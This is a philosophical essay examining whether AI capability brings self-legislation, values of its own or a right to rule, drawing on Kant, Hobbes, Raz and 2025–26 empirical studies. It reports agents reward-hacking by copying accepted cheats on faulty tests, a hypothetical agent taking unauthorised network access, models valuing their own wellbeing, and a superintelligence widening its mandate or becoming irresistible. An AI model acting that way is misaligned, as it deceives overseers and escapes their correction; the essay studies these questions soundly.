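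The philosopher Reza Negarestani also directly answers the objection from origins. In an essay in e-flux, he argues that the sources which make thought possible are necessary for its autonomy but don't adequately express it. On his view, we can understand what artificial general intelligence really is only in relation to thought's striving to determine itself. According to a review in Triple Ampersand (2019), Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) follows an imaginary automaton named Kanzi, whose adult guardians bring it into a kind of childhood through language and interaction. This upbringing doesn't count against Kanzi's autonomy, because it is how Kanzi acquires concepts.

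One way to reconstruct the case for the neorationalist claim is this.

1. A general intelligence has to make judgements, and not only produce correct outputs. To judge that a bridge is safe is to commit oneself to what follows from this, and to withdraw the judgement if the evidence goes against it.
2. An agent can commit itself in this way only if it treats some standards of reasoning as binding on itself.
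3. Because its intelligence is general, it can question any standard, including standards for what is worth doing.
4. An agent that could reject a standard, and holds itself to it because it finds good reasons for it, is self-legislating.

One objection is that the neorationalists have changed the subject, since a system might perform every task perfectly without committing itself to anything. The neorationalists could deny that such a system is possible, because in some work nobody has fixed the right answer in advance. Chemists who gave up phlogiston had to work out new standards of explanation and keep to them despite old habits. A system that could only imitate other people's standards couldn't take the first step, and one that didn't hold itself to its new standards would drift away from them. This argument is serious because it makes being bound by standards a condition of doing some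 tasks well.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give some support to the view that growing capability makes AI systems self-legislating. They observe that people still specify most AI systems' goals, but that agency doesn't require this, since natural agents form and modify their end goals. They add that the more of an agent's responses are wired in, the less it can adapt. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. But the developers removed only human ideas about how to play and kept the goal of winning, so AlphaZero got better without having to choose its goal or judge whether it was worthwhile.

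Reasoning well also doesn't ensure acting well. A mathematician can hold herself to strict standards of proof and still cheat on her taxes. An AI that discovers proofs has to meet those standards, at least in what it produces, but it might use the results for any purpose. As with Totschnig's argument, the ability to question a purpose doesn't guarantee that the answer will motivate the agent. Kantians hope to solve this problem by showing that bad purposes are incoherent, but the example of the consistent paperclip maker suggests that they can't always do so.

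According to Triple Ampersand, Negarestani sees the autonomy of a general intelligence as the collective labour of agents who interact through language. If so, skill alone doesn't make a system self-legislating, because it also needs others who hold it to what it has said.

Suppose the billing agent promises an engineer on Monday that it will not touch the customer records, and on Tuesday the company starts a fresh copy with no memory of this. If the fresh copy changes the records, the engineer can complain to the company, but it would be strange to accuse the agent of breaking its promise. To be answerable, the agent would need a lasting identity, a memory of its commitments and colleagues who treated those commitments as its own. The agent's skill could encourage people to provide these things, as the causal reading would predict, but skill alone would not be enough.

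The neorationalists may therefore be right that one kind of intelligence includes self-legislation. If "capability" means being an answerable participant in reasoning, it includes self-legislation by definition. If it means performing tasks well, the neorationalists have made a good case that some tasks involve self-legislation, chiefly those that require new standards of reasoning. They have not shown that this self-legislation extends to principles of conduct.

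| Account | Condition for self-legislation | Could capability alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian: coherent reasons (Hooker and Kim) | Acting only for reasons that could hold for everyone | Partly. It lets a system run the test, but the system must also act on the result. |
| Kantian: moral feeling (Schönecker) | Feeling respect for the moral law | Only if feeling comes with capability, which nobody knows. |
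| Kantian: inclination (Chakraborty and Bhuyan) | Choosing the law over one's inclinations | No. It also takes inclinations and a will that can overcome them. |
| Hierarchical (Frankfurt) | Acting on motives that one endorses on reflection | Partly. It improves reflection, but the endorsement must also be effective. |
| Authenticity and competency (Formosa and colleagues) | Having values of one's own, critical reflection, self-respect and worthwhile options | No. Reflection is a skill, but the other conditions depend on history, attitude and permission. |
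| Biological (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Sustaining oneself, and so having norms of one's own | No. A bacterium meets the condition with hardly any capability. |
| Neorationalist (Negarestani and Wolfendale) | Holding oneself to standards that one could reject, for reasons | Yes, if capability includes being answerable to others. Unproven if it means only performing tasks. |

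## Do current AI models have values of their own?

If growing capability tends to make AI systems self-legislating, more capable models should increasingly have stable values that guide their conduct and that nobody chose for them. Such values wouldn't be enough for self-legislation, since a deep-seated craving can have the same features, but a system with no stable values would have nothing to bind itself to. In the best-known search for such values, researchers ask models to choose between outcomes and check whether the choices are consistent with one another.

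### Fitting a model's choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, which gave them the probability that a model would pick one outcome over the other instead of a single choice.

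They then looked for a utility function, a set of scores for all the outcomes, that would reproduce these probabilities. In their version each outcome x has an average score μx and a variance σx², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fall in poverty has an average score of 1.5, the kayak 0.5 and a gift of $10 −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 84% of the time, and the kayak over the $10 equally often. The same scores predict that it will choose the fall in poverty over the $10 about 98% of the time. If a model's answers match such predictions for pairs that the researchers left out of the fitting, its preferences are coherent. If it usually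 preferred the $10 to the fall in poverty, no set of scores would fit.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z, and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

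No developer would want some of these preferences. GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, as the finality argument would predict. Models from different companies grew more alike as they improved, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, nobody chose these preferences, and the models acquired them from text written by millions of people.

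This is the best direct evidence for the causal reading, because it shows coherent, unchosen preferences becoming more pronounced as capability grows. Its value depends on whether the models' answers reflect preferences that carry over to other situations or ones produced by being asked the question.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on two scales. The first had four points, so the model had to favour one country at least slightly, and it ranked the countries unequally, much as in *Utility Engineering*. The second added a neutral midpoint, which GPT-4o chose in 100% of the comparisons.

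Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether wording mattered. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the scores stayed highly correlated. But every variation still forced a choice, so these tests don't address Khan and colleagues' criticism. The correlation across many different outcomes can also stay high when the rankings of disputed outcomes change, because models will rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike under nearly any wording.

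Mazeika and colleagues have a better reply, which is that their method can detect indifference without a neutral option. When a model has no firm preference, it tends to give the same letter whichever option comes first, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split. They still found unequal values for lives. However, a slight tilt in a forced choice might not be a value that the model would act on. A doctor who had to choose between two equally sick patients might favour the younger one, but it would be odd to infer from this how many old patients she would sacrifice to save a young one.

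The question is also ambiguous. It asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and doesn't mention that the people in the other option will die. A model might reasonably take it to mean which piece of news would be more welcome.

A prompt's wording can hide a model's consistent answer as well as create one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to kill one person and save several others. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", which a model may refuse to answer for safety reasons because it sounds like a request for advice. With such problems removed, all four OpenAI models tested converged on pulling the lever.

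The exchange rates for lives have a further weakness, because they depend on the size of the gaps between scores and not only on their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' numerical judgements were consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that $20 would compensate that person for swapping the first item for the second. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. The models were estimating what a person would want, not what they themselves wanted, so the finding is only indirect evidence. But it is a reason to trust a model's rankings more than any ratio calculated from them.

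### Preferences that don't motivate

A value should affect what an agent does when nobody is asking about its values. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found wasn't limited to older models.

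Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. A panel of AI judges compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

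| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to work hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, even though the models' response to the plea shows that they could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will influence behaviour elsewhere.

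A conscientious translator would also do equally good work whichever charity her client supported, so the result could reflect professionalism rather than an absence of values. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But neither explanation fits the last row well, because the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. So the values that influenced the models' work in this experiment were probably ones somebody had chosen, and the rankings nobody had chosen had no visible effect.

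### Wrong goals and random mistakes

Hidden values might also show up in how models fail. A model that consistently pursued something its developer didn't intend would tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to examine whether more capable models fail like agents with the wrong goal or like agents with no steady goal.

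They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, and *variance* is the scatter of its answers around that average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Scores range from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely random. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The models were Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

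Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every kind of task. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since a model's longer attempts at the same science question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled desire to survive.

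Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

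Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 varies less, but its incoherence is 60%. Even high incoherence doesn't show that a system lacks goals, just as a darts player whose throws miss in every direction may still be aiming at the board.

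*The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering* are compatible, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently when it answers with one letter and still make scattered mistakes in an hour of work. Together they suggest that more capable models have more consistent preferences, but that many of their failures are unrelated to those preferences. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

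Hägele and colleagues based that forecast only on tasks with clear correct answers, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a model on a badly specified objective. The hacking incidents of 2026 fit this worry better than they fit random failure, because the models kept working on the exercise they had been set. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help. Coding agents that test and repair their own work already correct some of their errors, so the link between long tasks and incoherence may be weaker for them.

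### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Agents can also pick up behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told the agent to give up and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway.

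Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and shared a file of their colleagues' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate of other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and more than threefold, to 58%, for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

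Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed only what the agents learned about it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Approval and seeing a method that worked therefore both mattered a great deal.

The agents had a rule and abandoned it because of what others did and what a checking program accepted. This looks like a clear case of heteronomy, but people also learn norms from those around them, and an outside origin alone doesn't make a principle heteronomous. The label might even have given the agents a reason to drop the rule, just as a new employee who sees her manager approve a forbidden shortcut may sensibly conclude that the written rule is out of date.

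Even on that charitable interpretation, the agents were working out what someone else would accept. An agent that held itself to a rule against cheating would still have a reason to follow it after learning that cheats were accepted. The cheating also faded too easily to count as a new principle. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

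The experiments are evidence against stable values in most of the models tested, because one line in a file influenced them more than an explicit instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception, but its steadiness may not extend to every setting or version. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Self-legislation also requires more than steadiness under pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 may have refused to cheat because it accepts the reasons against cheating, or because Anthropic trained it firmly not to.

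### When training produces the endorsement

Anthropic wants the first explanation to be true. It publishes and trains Claude on a constitution that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In the version released in January 2026, Anthropic explains the reasons for most of the principles and says it hopes Claude will examine them and come to endorse them as its own. It also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

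Even if sincere, the endorsement is equally weak evidence that Claude has accepted the values on reflection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model accepts its principles for their reasons and an 80% chance that it has only learned to agree. When asked, the first kind of model would endorse the principles 98% of the time and the second kind 95% of the time. After an endorsement, the observer should raise the 20% estimate to only about 20.5%.

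Disagreement would normally be more informative than agreement, since training works against it. But Anthropic's constitution invites Claude to disagree, so the company may also have trained some polite dissent into the model. An objection would be better evidence if it were specific, well argued and unwelcome to Anthropic.

Human upbringing creates a similar problem, but a child taught to say grace can leave home as an adult and stop. A model can encounter many opposing arguments quickly, but it seldom gains comparable independence, because its developer continues to decide what the next round of training will reward.

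The constitution makes the question harder by giving priority to human oversight of AI. It asks Claude not to undermine that oversight even where Claude's own ethical judgement favours doing so, and Anthropic doesn't want this to depend on Claude accepting Anthropic's reasons. The rule looks like deliberate heteronomy, but Claude could still be legislating for itself if it agreed that nobody can yet verify an AI's judgement. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic who knows that her judgement is unreliable at parties may decide never to drink, however persuasive the case for one glass seems at the time. She legislates for herself if she accepts the reason for having a rule that ignores the arguments of the moment. However, Claude is supposed to behave identically whether or not it agrees with the rule, so its obedience can't show whether it does.

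Researchers could learn more by training copies of a model on different principles, some of them supported by bad arguments, and rewarding every copy equally for approving of its own. If all the copies defended their principles with the same confidence, their approval would depend on the reward. If the copies with poorly supported principles criticised them anyway, reasons would have some influence apart from the reward. The principles would have to be unfamiliar, because otherwise a model could repeat criticisms it had read.

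Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named its highest-scoring option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. A developer can therefore replace many of a model's values and leave much of their coherence intact, so coherence can't show that the values are the model's own.

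A different test would separate responding to reasons from seeking approval, as Vaid separated the cheat from its label. Suppose a model has learned not to share medical records because patients have a right to privacy. In one case, the patient has consented in writing, so the reason no longer applies. In another, the patient hasn't consented, but a log shows colleagues sharing records and a supervisor accepting it. A model that accepts the rule for its reason should share the record in the first case and refuse in the second. A model that has only learned the rule might refuse in both, and one that seeks approval might share in both. The cases would need to be far from anything in the model's training, and the model would have to believe they were real, which is difficult because models now often suspect they are being tested. Even a model that passed might only have learned to respond to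 reasons in the way its developer rewarded, though well-brought-up children also learn to respond to reasons in the way their parents rewarded.

### What models can report about themselves

These experiments would be less necessary if a model could accurately report why it holds a value. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 models said about their values with the choices they made. The models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract comparisons, and then faced 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflicted. The researchers measured how well the stated ranking matched the one implied by the models' choices, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

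When models had to pick a side every time, the match between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely. It improved when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because only their firm preferences then counted, and for the largest Llama 3.1 model it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. With these options, the match was also closer in more capable models, which is modest evidence that capability improves self-report. But only 16 models had capability scores, and a second statistical measure of the trend was inconclusive. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the match fell to around zero or below.

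Mahajan and colleagues then added each model's own ranking of values to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A person who regarded a ranking as binding should find it easier to follow after a reminder. Many models instead followed theirs less closely, and the Claude models did so consistently. A list of 16 abstract values is hard to apply to a concrete dilemma, and few people could live by one either. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the models treated their stated values as laws.

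One self-report in Vaid's experiments seems to have been accurate. Agents that copied an accepted cheat often wrote in their reasoning that the team's records showed the approach was acceptable, and changing the label did change how often they copied. Vaid trusts the label experiments more than the written reasoning, because other research has found that such reasoning can leave out what caused a model's behaviour.

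Researchers can also study a model's internal activity instead of what it says, using a *probe*, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in that activity. Vaid built one to detect whether a small Llama model had information that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is a model working alone and 1 is a model told outright that it could cheat, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this result supports the agents' explanation only weakly.

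Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's scores for outcomes, and the probes were more accurate in larger models. The model's rankings of outcomes therefore have some basis inside it and aren't invented as it answers. But the probes may only be detecting the model's knowledge of what people generally consider good, and a model could have that knowledge without caring about any of it.

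Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using probes to measure agency separately from intelligence. They would look for rigid preferences, the ability to proceed without oversight, and persistence despite obstacles, and then increase or decrease each one. They prefer internal measurements because a deceptive model could manipulate its answers. They haven't tested the idea. A successful test would show that these properties can vary while intelligence stays the same, but it would also give the developer another way to control any values the model had come to hold.

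### Whose goals are they?

Some legal scholars think AI agents already have goals of their own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant consults dozens of other agents, and months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection, which nobody had asked for. They argue that agents pursue a task as they understand it, and that their objectives emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. They conclude that the law should give AI agents incentives directly, as well as holding people responsible for them.

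They say explicitly that this argument doesn't depend on consciousness. It doesn't depend on self-legislation either. For their purposes, a goal is an agent's own if it steers the agent and differs from what its makers and users want. For example, a garbled order can send a regiment to a hill that no general meant to attack. Taking that hill is then the regiment's own goal, although no soldier chose it and all of them think they are obeying. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that AI agents have goals of their own in this sense, but it doesn't show that the agents have examined those goals or hold themselves to them.

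Incentives work only if an agent changes its behaviour when the consequences change. Zhou and Ackerman found that offering models the outcomes they ranked highest didn't improve their work, which suggests that some incentives may fail. But a legal penalty could work by affecting the agent's ability to complete its assigned task. If breaking into a network meant losing the computing time needed for its job, an agent trying to finish that job would have a reason not to break in, regardless of how it valued Japanese and American lives.

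A penalty also has to reach the right agent, and Arbel and colleagues admit that present systems are hard to divide into units with stable, coherent goals. A swarm of copies may share one goal or have several competing ones. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and companies that did this badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect this process to produce agents with lasting, coherent goals. If they are right, the stability would come largely from property rights and competition, which lawmakers would have to introduce, and greater capability alone wouldn't produce it.

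## Does greater knowledge or strength give a right to rule?

Of the three disputed properties, sovereignty seemed the hardest to get from capability alone, because it is a right rather than a skill. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives the best reason to doubt this. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a being nobody could resist would have a right to rule everyone because of its power. He was writing about God, but most of his reasoning would apply to any sufficiently powerful ruler, including a machine.

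### Irresistible power

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", Hobbes argues that God's right to rule comes from his power, not from having created people, as though they owed him obedience out of gratitude. On Hobbes's reading, God justified Job's suffering by pointing to his own power, whereas Job's friends had assumed that Job must have sinned to suffer so much.

1. Where there is no government, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
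2. Nobody can enforce that right, so people are safer if they all give it up and agree on a ruler.
3. Someone with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up.
4. Therefore such a being would keep its right to rule.

Hobbes concludes: "To those therefore whose power is irresistible, the dominion of all men adhereth naturally." In his argument, everyone starts with the right to rule, so irresistible power doesn't create that right. It only means its holder doesn't have to give the right up.

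No human being has ever been in that position. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies. In *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, he defines equals as those who can do equal things to each other, the greatest of which is killing. Human rulers therefore need a covenant. *The Sovereign* describes it, in modern wording, as though each person told every other that they would authorise one man or assembly to govern them, provided the other did the same.

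By this standard, an AI system that outperformed everyone at every task would still be the equal of two technicians who could cut its power. However capable it became, it would have no more right to rule than anyone else until people could no longer stop it even by acting together. But a program running in a thousand data centres has no single body to kill, so an AI might one day meet this condition, which Hobbes thought only God met.

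If greater knowledge or strength gave an AI a right to rule, it would be a right that people had no duty to respect. Hobbes holds that nothing is unjust where there is no common power, so two hungry people can have a right to the same apple, and neither wrongs the other by taking it. Likewise, an AI with such a right would do no wrong by ruling, and people would do no wrong by sabotaging it. Authority differs from this kind of right because it gives people a reason to obey. Hobbes thinks the weak do have reason to honour the strong, in hope of benefit, for fear of harm or in thanks for past favours. But hope and fear are reasons to obey anyone who can help or hurt them, whether or not that person has authority.

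Even irresistible power over someone doesn't make that person a subject. Hobbes says that God properly reigns only over people who believe in him and acknowledge his commands. Stones and animals aren't his subjects because they can't understand commands, and atheists are his enemies. If an AI imprisoned everyone who rejected its orders, its prisoners would be its enemies, not its subjects. If it rearranged the world without telling anyone what to do, it would be a king only metaphorically, as God is king of stones and animals.

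Hobbes also describes an easier route to sovereignty, through conquest. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he says that a conqueror's right comes from the conquered people's promise to obey him in return for their lives, not from the victory. He considers such promises binding even when people make them out of fear. An AI that was merely very dangerous could become sovereign in this way, but it would need people's promises as well as strength. Most people today would disagree with Hobbes that a promise made under threat of death is binding.

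### What the gunman lacks

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), denies that strength can produce a right. If it did, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and people could rightly disobey as soon as they could get away with it. Such a right would add nothing to strength. Rousseau imagines a robber with a pistol stopping a traveller at the edge of a wood. The traveller has to give up his purse, but he would do no wrong by hiding it if he could.

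Hobbes can answer part of this, because nobody can become stronger than an irresistible ruler or get away with disobeying it. The robber is harder for him to answer, because if the traveller has no duty to hand over a purse he could hide, the robber can't create that duty by searching his pockets.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. A gunman's victim is *obliged* to hand over his money, because he will be shot if he refuses, but he has no *obligation* to do so. Someone who owes tax has an obligation to pay even if the tax office will never find out. For Hart, obligations come from rules that people accept as standards and use to criticise themselves and each other. An AI that controlled every weapon and power station could oblige everyone to follow its orders, but without such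 rules nobody would have an obligation to do so.

Hart's distinction between being obliged and having an obligation helps to predict behaviour. People who pay a gunman only because of his threat stop paying when the threat is gone, while many taxpayers would pay without an audit. This answers a follower of Hobbes who might object that Hart is only describing how English speakers use the words "obliged" and "obligation".

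David Hume thought no ruler could survive on force alone. In his essay "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), he points out that subjects always outnumber their rulers, so rulers depend on opinion, including the opinion that they have a right to rule. He gives the example of a sultan of Egypt, who might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards by their opinions.

Hume's observation is about rulers who need human guards. Even tyrants have usually needed some people to accept their title. An AI system capable of directing enough machines to defend itself wouldn't need anyone's good opinion, so it might hold on to power that almost nobody thought it had a right to.

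### Knowing better than everyone else

Knowledge seems a better basis for a right to rule than strength, since people often have good reason to do what an expert tells them. But the philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy", to infer that someone should be in charge because they know best. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but objects that being right doesn't explain why anyone else has to obey. For example, a neighbour who knows more about money than you do may be right that your kitchen extension is a mistake, but that doesn't entitle her to forbid it.

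Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, but they had to be warned about its limitations and couldn't let it determine the sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Rost points out that even predicting better than every judge wouldn't give a program the right to decide who goes to prison.

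The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that expertise can give someone authority over others. On his *service conception*, a party has authority over people who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directives then replace those people's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. Raz limits this to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.

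### An AI that sets the dose

Suppose an AI system chooses the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 90 cases out of 100, and an experienced doctor does so in 70. Too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The AI and the doctor choose the same dose in 70 cases, and that dose is right in 65 of them. In the 30 cases where they disagree, the AI is right 25 times and the doctor five times.

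| The doctor's policy | Correct doses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Relies on her own judgement | 70 |
| Follows her own judgement in a random half of the disagreements | 80 |
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Overrides the AI five times, when she knows something it doesn't, and is right four times | 93 |

If the doctor compromises between her judgement and the AI's, her patients get ten fewer correct doses than if she always follows the AI. She already has a duty to give them the right dose, and she would fulfil it better by deferring. The AI therefore passes Raz's test for most of her decisions. It fails when a patient has just told her that he has been vomiting up his tablets and the AI has no record of this.

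The AI's authority also varies from person to person. Raz says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although other people are. Similarly, a specialist who got 95 doses right would have no general reason to defer to the AI, though a doctor less accurate than the AI should.

The AI's authority also does not extend to deciding whether the patient takes warfarin at all. He may care more about climbing mountains without fear of bleeding than about lowering his risk of a stroke, and he has reason to make that choice himself. Even perfect predictions of the consequences of each option would not give an AI the right to choose for him.

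Even an AI that passes Raz's test may not have a right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall has objected that a person with real authority can hold others to account for disobeying, which doesn't follow from being a better guide to their reasons. If the doctor carelessly ignores the dose the AI recommended and the patient bleeds, the patient and the hospital have a complaint against her, but the AI doesn't.

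Even if dosing counts as a domain, the AI is not supreme within it, because the hospital that decided to use the AI can stop using it, and a drug regulator can overrule them both. Like Bodin's lieutenant, the AI exercises a power that someone else can take back. A sovereign also has authority over all its subjects, even those who would not do better by obeying it, but the AI loses its authority over any doctor who becomes better at dosing than it is.

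Raz's account still supports the popular inference more than Hobbes's does. On Hobbes's account, capability makes no difference until a system is irresistible, whereas on Raz's, every improvement could add some questions on which people would do better to defer. A system that surpassed everyone in medicine, tax policy and flood defence might therefore have a good deal of authority. But people can't know that they should defer without evidence that the system is better. A hospital can get this evidence by giving some patients the AI's doses and others the doctor's, but a country can't run its economy both with and without an AI in charge and compare the results.

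Rost adds that a system far more capable than its subjects could change the conditions under which they judge it. It could also predict how they would measure its performance and shape those measurements. Its authority would then rest on measurements that it alone might be able to check against what people cared about.

### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost imagines giving a superintelligence a limited role in government, such as monitoring treaties or threats to human survival. Its constitutional mandate covers only that task, and human institutions must renew the mandate regularly and can suspend or dissolve the system. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. Even so, it fails four of six tests for structural reasons, so those failures would remain however designers built it.

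| Test | What passing it takes | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | It is open, answers for what it does and faces penalties | Better technology might be enough |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Better technology might be enough, but this is contested |
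| Non-domination | People can effectively challenge and control it | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Government survives if it fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

The test of legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power has to be justifiable to citizens by reasons they can understand. Rost distinguishes two ways to fail this test. Reasoning is *opaque* if people lack the tools to inspect it, as with COMPAS, whose developer kept its details a trade secret. It is *incomprehensible* if people couldn't follow it even with full access. Only incomprehensible reasoning causes a structural failure, because better tools could make opaque reasoning visible.

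In Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is unfree in this sense, and so are people ruled by a benevolent superintelligence they can't control.

The subsidiarity problem arises even if everyone behaves well. Legislatures that see the system succeed at one task may vote democratically to give it another, and then another. In an emergency, the system may exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because its intervention worked. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, so a system that detects connections between them can always find a reason to widen its remit.

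Rost argues that some safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, replace him and see whether inflation is on target, because these checks are largely independent. With a radically more capable system, openness, questioning and penalties would all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance, so losing that ability would weaken all three. On this account, greater capability makes rightful rule harder to achieve, which is nearly the opposite of the popular inference that it gives a right to rule.

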